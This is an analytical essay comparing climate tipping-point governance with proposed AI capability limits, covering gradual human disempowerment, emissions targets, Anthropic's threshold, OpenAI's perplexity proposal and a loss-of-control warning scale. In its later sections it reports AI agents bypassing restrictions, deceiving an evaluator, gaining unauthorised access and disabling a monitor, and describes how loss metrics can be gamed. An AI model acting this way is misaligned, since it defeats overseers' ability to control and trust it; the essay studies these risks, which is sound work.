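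Steadily growing dependence on AI would not be enough for their argument. Suppose a government's capacity to do its own work starts at 100 and falls by 3 a year as it delegates to AI. The capacity it would need to take the work back starts at 20 and rises by 2 a year, as more systems come to depend on AI. For 16 years the government could take the work back at once. In year 20 it has a capacity of 40 and needs 60, so it no longer can. But it still has control, because it can keep the AI running while it trains more staff and simplifies its systems, and take the work back when it is ready.

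A government that has lost its skilled staff can order a training programme, so the loss becomes permanent only if the government can no longer choose to rebuild. Authority differs from the other things people might lose because they need it to get everything else back. If the people who want to retrain the staff have lost their say over the government, they cannot get it to order the training.

People could lose influence irreversibly without a tipping point. Their influence might shrink by the same small amount every year because companies and ministries keep choosing to delegate to AI, without the decline accelerating or becoming self-sustaining. Below some level, people could still not win their influence back. But that level is a limit on what people can do, and it would shift with their allies, their organisation and the strength of their opponents. Society need not change abruptly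 when people fall below it.

The usual warning sign of a fold, slower recovery from small disturbances, might therefore never appear. In the government example, capacity falls by 3 in each of years 15, 16 and 17. Anyone worried about this kind of loss would do better to check directly whether people can still overrule an AI system on something important, and whether their decision takes effect.

The argument therefore still works without a tipping point, but it is harder to make. People might cross an early tipping point before they understood the danger, so a few years of inattention would be enough to make the loss of control irreversible. Without one, people could still turn back until late in the decline, and anyone making the argument has to explain why they don't in all that time. Competition and rising prosperity are plausible reasons, but Jedlička's examples of strikes and revolts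 cast doubt on whether they would be enough.

The argument also holds only if the loss is almost worldwide. The Enabling Act seemed permanent to people inside Germany, and it ended because foreign armies defeated the government that relied on it. Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment they fear "global and permanent", but its permanence depends heavily on its being global. If even a few capable countries kept people in charge, they could train officials for the other countries, shelter their opposition or refuse to trade with their automated companies.

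Jedlička doubts that the outcome would be so uniform, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which hold back will become too weak to matter. Nobody can yet say who is right, and whether the loss would be permanent depends more on the answer than on the exact shape of the decline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that failing to recover by some date would not show that the loss is permanent. Showing that requires explaining why every realistic way back would stay closed.

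## Did climate governance treat thresholds adequately?

Governments recognised in 1992 that warming could become dangerous. But the limits they later agreed on left little room for error, and they have not cut emissions fast enough to stay within them. Governments could not have known exactly where the thresholds were, so the five tests in the table don't require that knowledge.

| Test | Verdict |
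|---|---|
| Did governments recognise the danger? | Yes, though only in general terms |
| Did their limits leave a margin? | Perhaps at first, but not by current estimates |
| Did their conduct follow the limits? | No, though projected warming has fallen |
| Did anyone watch for the thresholds? | Scientists did, but the climate treaties give nobody that job |
| Did they plan for crossing one? | Only in part, and the plan depends on removing carbon dioxide later |

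### The danger that governments named in 1992

In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments committed to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They did not specify the level, but they agreed to reach it soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, which implies a limit on the pace of warming as well as the amount.

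Two years earlier, an international group of scientific advisers had proposed limiting the rate of warming to 0.1 °C per decade. The temperature targets that governments later adopted don't limit the rate, although the Utrecht simulations suggest it could determine whether the Atlantic circulation collapses. The world is now warming at more than twice the proposed limit.

The convention covers gradual harm as well as sudden shifts, and few people spoke of climate tipping points when it was adopted. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's rise in climate debates to a 2005 lecture by James Hansen, who argued that tipping points should help determine what counts as dangerous interference. The first major assessment of tipping points, in 2008, acknowledged that few were convincingly established. It gave the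 political demand for binding temperature targets as one reason for the assessment.

Governments passed the first test because they accepted that some level of interference with the climate would be dangerous and that they had to stay below it. They left it to later negotiations to set that level.

### Where 2 °C and 1.5 °C came from

The figure of 2 °C is older than the convention. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than about 2 °C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. In 1990 the advisers warned that the climate might respond in rapid and unpredictable ways above 1 °C, and that the risk of grave damage would rise quickly above 2 °C. The European Union adopted the higher figure in 1996, and the UN climate talks did so in 2010.

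Small island states and other vulnerable countries pressed for 1.5 °C because rising seas threatened them well before 2 °C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both figures but requires countries only to pursue efforts towards the lower one. The agreement's parties also asked the IPCC to assess what 1.5 °C of warming would mean. The IPCC reported in 2018, so the target came before the main scientific assessment of it.

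Kopp and colleagues accept that fear of sudden shifts arguably contributed to these targets, but say governments relied largely on evidence of economic harm and the need to protect vulnerable people. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell interpret the use of two figures as a sign of deep uncertainty about where danger begins.

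If engineers know only that an old bridge will fail under a load of between 10 and 30 tonnes, a weight limit with a safety margin would be below 10 tonnes. Neither climate target has such a margin, because both are above the lowest estimated thresholds for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and above the central estimate for coral reefs.

However, these estimates have fallen over time. Around 2001 the IPCC considered large-scale shifts likely only above about 5 °C of warming, so a 2 °C limit seemed to leave a wide margin. The advisers of 1990 had been more worried. Governments later moved towards a lower limit, though only as a goal to pursue. They probably had a margin according to the mainstream science of the 1990s and lost it because the science changed faster than the targets.

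The scenarios behind the targets allow for further risk. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the latest summary of the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual emissions report, which compares countries' pledges with such scenarios. In UNEP's scenario for staying below 2 °C, warming has a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.9 °C. That leaves about a one-in-three chance of a higher peak, even if every country does its part.

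### Do tipping points make bad targets?

Kopp and colleagues argue against basing climate targets on tipping points, partly because the term is poorly defined. In popular use, a tipping point is both abrupt and self-sustaining, but the loss of an ice sheet is not abrupt on a human timescale. Some writers have also applied the term to social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. Kopp and colleagues would prefer researchers to specify whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.

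They also doubt that tipping points motivate people to act. Research in social psychology suggests that people respond most to threats that seem certain and close, and tipping points are uncertain and distant. Democracies tend to change policy after a visible crisis such as a flood, whereas an ice sheet could cross its threshold without anyone noticing.

There is little direct evidence on whether warnings about tipping points motivate people, as Kopp and colleagues acknowledge. In one survey, the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts about whether society could respond to them effectively. In an experiment, people who were told about climate change with tipping points did not differ significantly from people who were told about steady change in how controllable they thought climate change was. This suggests that warnings about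 tipping points motivate people no better than ordinary warnings do, but it gives no sign that they do worse.

The objection to using tipping points as targets is stronger, because the estimated threshold ranges for most systems are too wide to yield a single number. No research has found anything physically special about 1.5 °C. If scientists knew that reefs and ice sheets would be lost at exactly 1.50 °C, enormous efforts to stop at 1.49 °C would be worthwhile, but a government that waited for such a precise threshold before choosing a limit might never choose one.

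Many people mistake 1.5 °C for a physical threshold. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which participants in the UN climate talks commonly confused tipping points with negotiated temperature targets. They do not report how many participants were confused. Since these participants negotiated the targets for a living, the confusion was probably at least as common among the public.

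Such confusion could do harm. Governments that expect a catastrophe at 1.5 °C might try risky emergency measures to stay below it, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Once the world has passed 1.5 °C, some people might decide that further effort is pointless, and others might stop believing scientists if nothing dramatic happens. Kopp and colleagues offer several of these effects as hypotheses for researchers to test, which should soon be possible because warming is about to pass 1.5 °C. They want governments to present 1.5 °C as a policy benchmark chosen to limit the total harm, and to treat every fraction of a degree above or below it as important.

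### The case for governing tipping points directly

The Global Tipping Points Report 2025 from the University of Exeter argues instead that tipping points pose "distinct and urgent governance needs" that ordinary climate policy does not meet. It mainly proposes to "frontload" emissions cuts, which means making them early enough to minimize both the peak temperature and the time spent above 1.5 °C.

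The report also recommends that governments reduce other pressures on systems near their thresholds, for example by limiting overfishing on reefs and deforestation in the Amazon. It recommends that governments, banks and international organisations include tipping points in their risk assessments, and that societies prepare for the consequences before a system tips. It also treats prevention as a human rights issue, citing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' recognition of a right to a safe climate.

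Both sides want rapid emissions cuts, so it is fair to ask what the idea of a tipping point adds. Kopp and colleagues propose that the idea is useful for governance only if people can specify what they would do if, and only if, they knew that a tipping point was near. Some coastal planners already allow for rapid ice loss without a special policy on tipping points. For most other systems, Kopp and colleagues see no options apart from faster emissions cuts and geoengineering.

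Frontloading emissions cuts is the best answer to that test. If harm depended only on the temperature in 2100, a country could emit more now and remove the carbon dioxide later without doing more harm. With thresholds, a route that peaks higher or stays warm for longer can do more lasting damage to reefs and ice sheets than another route to the same temperature. The principle that every fraction of a degree matters also favours a lower peak, but it gives no reason to expect some of the damage to remain after the temperature falls.

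Preparing for the consequences of crossing a threshold is also a fairly good response to the risk. Northwest Europe is adapting to hotter summers, but a collapse of the AMOC would bring it severe winters. A plan that considers only steady warming could therefore leave farmers and power companies unprepared for severe winters.

Little governance of climate tipping points exists yet. The Exeter report describes the field as being in an "early agenda-setting phase", 33 years after governments promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate system.

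### How far projected warming has fallen

Governments can limit the danger by keeping to a benchmark even if it isn't a physical threshold, but they are not on course to do so. In October 2026 UNEP projected 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries carry out their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

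Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* recounts that projected warming was 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The projection has therefore fallen by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 °C. Not all of this drop is due to climate policy, because solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasts and projection methods have changed. Still, 0.7 °C would equal half of all the warming so far.

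| UNEP report | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Warming by 2100 if countries meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

The figures for the first two years come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The table shows that progress can reverse. If countries also meet their long-term net-zero promises, the projection falls to 2.1 °C, but this too is higher than a year earlier. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who helped write the latest report, attributes the change mainly to policy roll-backs in the United States.

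Emissions have not yet clearly begun to fall. They grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, reaching the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

UNEP's most ambitious remaining scenario requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%. That leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035. The gap would have been 25 billion under the scenario UNEP used a year earlier, but Rogelj warns that the smaller figure is not a sign of progress. UNEP had to replace the old scenario, in which warming peaked at about 1.6 °C, because it assumed cuts that countries never made. In the new one, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C. Anyone who tracks only the gap could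 therefore mistake a weaker benchmark for progress by countries.

### The court opinion and the summit in Antalya

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges unanimously found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, under general international law as well as the climate treaties. They treated 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal that countries had agreed on, and held that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition. A state that breaches these duties may have to pay compensation.

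The opinion is not binding, though courts elsewhere can rely on it. It makes weak pledges riskier for governments, and it gives the negotiated 1.5 °C figure legal weight whether or not any tipping point lies there. A policy benchmark has an advantage here over a physical threshold, because lawyers would struggle to enforce a limit that scientists can give only as a wide range.

Sixteen months later, countries met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, the annual UN climate conference. It ran two days late and became the longest in the talks' history. The Turkish and Australian organisers had drafted an overall agreement, the Antalya pact. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the pact reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal and acknowledged that temperatures would probably exceed it in the coming years, but did not explicitly call for a move away from fossil fuels.

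Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for insisting on a reference to fossil fuels that more than 100 developing countries did not support. They say many of these countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak provisions on finance. Because the talks proceed by consensus, a determined group of countries can block a text they find too weak or too strong.

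The conference adopted many smaller decisions, including limited ones on support for countries hit by climate disasters. About 80 countries also signed up to a target for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. But delegates postponed decisions on the UN programme for more ambitious emissions cuts and on guidance for future pledges, the parts of the process most relevant to keeping within a temperature limit.

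Governments' conduct therefore fails the test, but the targets have helped somewhat, even if countries miss them by a degree. The world was heading for a higher temperature before countries adopted them.

### Why uncertainty about a threshold undermines cooperation

Countries agreed on a limit, pledged too little to meet it and adopted policies that fall short even of their pledges. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg offer an explanation that depends on nobody knowing where the threshold is, but doesn't require governments to be ignorant or dishonest.

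For example, suppose ten players decide how much to pay into a common fund, and every player loses 20 euros if the fund falls short of a threshold. Everyone knows the threshold is 100 euros, and the players agree to pay 10 euros each. Once nine have paid, the tenth can pay 10 euros to avoid losing 20. Keeping the agreement is in each player's interest, as long as they trust the others to keep it too.

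Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 euros. The group would still do best to pay 150 euros, because 15 euros each is less than a loss of 20. But one more euro now reduces the chance of falling short by only one percentage point, which is worth 2 euros to the group but only 20 cents to the player who pays it. Each player does better to pay nothing, and if they all reason this way, the fund stays empty and everyone loses 20 euros. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the shipping companies.

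| Where the threshold might be | What an extra euro is worth to the player who pays it | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 euros | 20 euros, if it completes the fund | Yes |
| 95 to 105 euros | 2 euros | Yes |
| 90 to 110 euros | 1 euro | Break-even |
| 50 to 150 euros | 20 cents | No |

As the range narrows, the result in this game changes abruptly at 20 euros. If scientists narrowed the range from 100 euros to 25, they would know much more about the threshold, but the players would still have no reason to pay.

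Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, does not change what a player who cares only about averages will pay. If the players know that the threshold is 100 euros and are equally likely to lose 15 or 25 euros by missing it, the average loss is still 20 euros.

In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people cooperate when they are unsure where a threshold lies or how much they would lose by crossing it. Groups could propose a collective target and pledge individual contributions before they paid. When players knew where the threshold was, avoiding it was "virtually assured", even if they did not know the size of the loss. When they did not know where it was, cooperation collapsed.

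Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold's location was. As in the made-up game, the theory predicted that cooperation would succeed when this uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above. The players' behaviour strongly supported this, changing sharply around that level.

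In games with an uncertain threshold, players tend to pledge less than their target requires and then contribute less than they pledged. The climate talks closely resemble this pattern. Governments have a target of 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, but their pledges would lead to 2.6 °C and their policies to 2.8 °C.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the cause is the same. The players did not know the game had anything to do with climate change, so their opinions about it cannot explain the results, but elections, oil companies and rivalry between countries also played no part. Governments negotiate for decades and can reward or punish each other through trade. They also differ greatly in wealth and in how much they stand to lose. Any of these differences could make cooperation easier or harder than in a laboratory.

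*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of these experiments, also reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. This is evidence, at least for negotiators, against the view of Kopp and colleagues that tipping points are poor motivators. It suggests that countries have done more to limit climate change than they would have if everyone had expected only gradual harm.

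Negotiators who mistook 1.5 °C for a known threshold may have had a stronger reason to cooperate, because they thought they knew how much warming would cause a catastrophe. If so, they will lose that reason once warming passes 1.5 °C without an obvious catastrophe, because they will no longer believe the threshold was there.

### Who is watching

Scientists measure the parts of the climate most likely to tip. Instruments across the Atlantic have monitored the AMOC since 2004, and satellites track the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets and heat stress on reefs. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, began an £81 million programme to develop early warnings of tipping in the Greenland ice sheet and the circulating current south of Greenland.

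These are research projects, and their funding can end. The climate treaties do not make anyone responsible for watching for thresholds and telling governments when one is close. Countries review their collective progress towards the Paris goals every five years, but the review focuses more on emissions, adaptation and finance than on the state of ice sheets. The IPCC assesses published research only once every several years, which is too slow to warn governments about reefs in time.

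Better monitoring might not have changed much so far. Early warning signals are not yet reliable enough to guide decisions, and the experiments suggest that a warning helps cooperation only if it greatly reduces the uncertainty. Someone must also be obliged to respond to the warning, and no climate body can order a country to close its coal plants. Governments therefore pass this test only in part.

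### Passing 1.5 °C and coming back

To stay below 1.5 °C, countries could have emitted no more than 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onwards, Health Policy Watch reports. That is about three years of emissions at the current rate. UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, published in September 2026, is about passing the limit for a time and then returning below it. According to Al-Monitor (2026), UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said 1.5 °C was still the goal but the world would now have to approach it "from above".

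Under UNEP's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. People would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by then, or eight years of today's emissions. That averages more than 4 billion tonnes a year, and UNEP says it is uncertain whether people can remove that much. Planting trees could lower temperatures by a tenth of a degree at most, according to Fortune (2026), so the rest of the cooling would depend on newer methods that some scientists call unreliable and expensive.

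*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) had already warned against counting on temperatures to fall again after an overshoot. The paper agrees that lowering temperatures would be better than holding them steady, because it would reduce long-term sea level rise. But the world after an overshoot would still differ from one that had avoided it, and coastal cities cannot base today's plans on cooling that might arrive many decades from now.

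Schleussner and colleagues are mainly concerned that the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than expected. Temperatures would then peak higher and might keep rising even after countries had met their targets. As insurance, they conclude, people would need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They doubt that this much removal is achievable, given its cost and the land and energy it would need, so they argue that only rapid emissions cuts in the near term would effectively reduce the risk.

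Relying on later carbon dioxide removal works only if reversing the damage turns out to be possible and affordable. *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* describes overshoot as an increasingly discussed way to put off a costly transition. It adds that, in climate models, many changes are largely reversible if certain thresholds are not crossed. A government can't check in advance whether an overshoot will cross those thresholds.

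Defenders of planning for overshoot reply that it is now unavoidable and that countries can only influence how large it is and how long it lasts. IIASA, a research institute whose staff helped write *Limiting Overshoot*, stresses that carbon removal must supplement emissions cuts, not replace them. But Climate Analytics objects in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that *Limiting Overshoot* barely mentions phasing out fossil fuels. Rob Jackson, a Stanford University climate scientist quoted in Fortune, calls overshoot and return the best hope but "absolutely not" likely.

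Both sides accept that a brief overshoot would probably be safe for an ice sheet but not for reefs, and that cutting emissions faster makes it easier to bring temperatures back down. They disagree less about the physics than about whether a plan to remove carbon dioxide later will make governments cut emissions less now. Governments' record so far supports critics of such plans, since each delay has led to a new scenario with a higher peak.

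The plan to return to 1.5 °C also includes little about what to do if a system tips along the way. Cooling the planet would not bring back a reef that seaweed had overrun, and it might come too late for the AMOC. Some coastal plans allow for rapid ice loss, but most countries have no comparable plans for the other systems. Preparing for those systems to tip would take money, and at COP31 countries could not agree on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change.

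## Do the limits now proposed for AI avoid the problems climate targets had?

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are benchmarks that people chose, like the 1.5 °C limit on warming. A company names an ability that would worry it, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes what it will do once a model has that ability. Nobody has shown that people lose control of AI at any of these thresholds, or that they are safe below them. Under the latest proposals, little happens to a company that crosses a threshold, which is also a weakness of the climate targets. The AI limits have a large advantage in that a few companies could stop training almost at once, while countries need decades to replace their power stations.

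### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which would leave people less time to understand one model before the next arrives. The threshold is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing, a document for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones.

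A forecast can trigger Anthropic's threshold, which leaves time to act before the threshold is actually reached. Countries, by contrast, will treat 1.5 °C as passed only when long-term warming has reached it. But Anthropic sets its own threshold, makes the forecast and decides what follows, so the extra time helps only as far as the company is willing to act on bad news about itself.

Reaching the threshold does not appear to have stopped development. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released on 4 December, describes an unreleased model from November that scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Under such policies, reaching a threshold usually triggers stronger safeguards and closer assessment, so continued development may be within the rules. The threshold therefore affects how a company develops AI more than how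 far it takes that development.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company expects these figures to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk assessors. That would be an improvement, because AI companies mostly measure themselves, whereas several independent groups measure global temperature.

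### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Developers train most models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, across a huge body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems, and successful attempts shape its later behaviour. Perplexity measures only the first stage. It is usually given as a logarithm:

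L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. L is the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It would be zero if the model gave each of those tokens a probability of 1.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes this as a measure for comparing developers. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the company's figures. The last column below converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

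| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small steps in perplexity come with very large differences in ability, so nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from the perplexity figure. Pachocki admits not knowing which abilities will come next. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

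On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a broader version of the proposal. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

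Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, under which developers would have to stop and wait, but it fairly describes what anyone has committed to so far. The 1992 climate convention likewise left its numerical limit to later negotiations, which took 18 years to adopt one.

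Limits that evolve can also be weakened, as UNEP's most ambitious emissions scenario was when countries failed to make the cuts it assumed. Developers who reached a perplexity limit before they had better monitors would face strong pressure to relax it. They could guard against this by specifying now, before any of them reaches the limit, what evidence would justify relaxing it.

Whether any margin is left is also unclear. A first limit at 0.70 would be at the edge of the range that worries Pachocki, who in late November described that range as still ahead. But OpenAI's agents had already bypassed their restrictions several times in 2026, so monitoring may have become inadequate at a loss that developers have already passed.

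| | 1.5 °C | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the limit** | Governments, by negotiation | Anthropic | Developers, by agreement |
| **What they measure** | Global temperature | How much AI speeds up AI research | Perplexity and other measurements |
| **What happens at the limit** | Nothing automatic | Development seems to continue | Developers wait for better monitoring |
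| **Margin** | None, by current estimates | Some time, because expectations count | Unknown until there is a number |

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

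Loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

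The measure is also easy to game. A company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and Kaplan thinks the company would give up almost nothing by doing so. For instance, it might leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and teach the model the same material later.

Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

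A limit on loss per token can also treat equally good models differently, even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage. One splits it into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and the other into 160 tokens with an average of 0.65. The total loss is 104 for both, but only the second model has crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this if everyone used the same test text.

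Pachocki already allows for "other measurements", so these objections count against relying on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who is unsure that perplexity is right for pacing but prefers it to computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

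The history of limits on computing power supports that preference. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that lawmakers were assuming larger pretraining runs would keep driving progress, just as companies were turning to other methods.

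Climate negotiators never had this difficulty. Countries can make weak pledges or choose accounting rules that make their emissions look lower, but they cannot lower the measured global temperature without cooling the planet.

### Abilities are not the same as dependence

All these limits apply to models or to the research that produces them. A mediocre model could run a tax office for 20 years, until nobody there remembered how to do the work, whereas an extremely capable one that never left the laboratory would take over none of the office's decisions. If developers froze AI at its present level, governments and companies could go on delegating to it for decades. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, the AI's ability stays constant throughout each run, and human skill still collapses when that ability is set at 0.9.

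Anthropic's figure for the share of its research done by AI comes closest to measuring dependence on AI, but it covers only one company. A government that wanted to prevent gradual disempowerment would have to limit or monitor delegation to AI directly.

One way is to restrict what AI systems may do on their own authority. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose three boundaries:

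- AI has no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using force, shutting down critical infrastructure or issuing binding legal judgments.
- AI does not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, power grids or large computing clusters.
- AI cannot expand its own permissions or abilities beyond a small fixed rate without outside approval.

They argue that safety then does not require proof that a system is always right, which nobody can provide. They start with irreversible decisions partly because small risks add up over many decisions. If each decision has a chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one loss in N decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one loss in a million decisions is about 63%. A system that makes 1,000 such decisions a day would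 reach a million in less than three years.

Shu and Wei measure control by multiplying how many decisions a system makes, how much each matters, how widely each takes effect, and the fraction that take effect without real outside review. That fraction includes decisions that people approve without properly checking them, which is a common way to evade review. An official who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so most of that authority has in practice passed to the software. Shu and Wei expect competition to erode the boundaries in this way. Their theorem is that people stay in charge if the boundaries hold, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It doesn't show that an institution under pressure will keep to them.

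The boundaries are also better suited to preventing a sudden disaster than a gradual loss of control. Gradual disempowerment consists largely of decisions that are each easy to reverse, such as not replacing a clerk who retires. To cover these, a government could treat losing the last few people able to do a job as an irreversible decision that requires approval.

### Regular practice without AI

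A rule requiring people to do some work without AI could also preserve their skills. It did so in Park and colleagues' simulations, though these can't show how much practice a real institution would need.

In an earlier case of technology replacing a skill, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It resumed the teaching in 2015, partly because officers worried that an enemy might disable the satellites. Other institutions, including the US Merchant Marine Academy, had never stopped teaching it, so there were still experts to learn from. The Navy reversed its decision fairly easily, but this might have been much harder if every school had dropped the subject.

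Having a tax office's staff work without AI for one week a year would take about 2% of their time. The larger cost is employing enough people to do the work without AI, when saving their salaries was a main reason for buying the software. A government might reasonably pay for those extra staff to run its power grid and courts, but not for processing parking fines.

### Warning levels for loss of control

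In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks so that it could warn of loss of control over AI. Its report, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing goals that training did not intend, and a gradual drift away from aligned behaviour. The report uses a scale to grade how much of this people have seen.

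| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
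| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, and corrections ineffective |

The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face does not fit easily on the scale. The agents were in training and evaluation, which suggests level 1. But they also deceived an evaluator, gained access without permission and compromised another company's systems, which are features of level 4. The lower levels assume that tests stay separate from the real world, and these tests did not.

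Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic life. But all seven indicators describe how AI systems behave, so none would change if a ministry lost its last qualified staff while its software kept working normally. To detect that, the scale would need indicators of how much people depend on AI, such as how long an office can function without it, or how often officials overrule its advice and have their decision carried out.

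These indicators are easier to interpret than early warning signals for the Atlantic circulation. An agent disabling its monitor is direct evidence of a problem, while slower recovery in sea temperatures points to one only through a chain of inference. But somebody must also be required to respond to a warning. Nobody has that duty under the climate treaties, and the think tank left specific measures to later publications.

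### Which lessons from climate carry over

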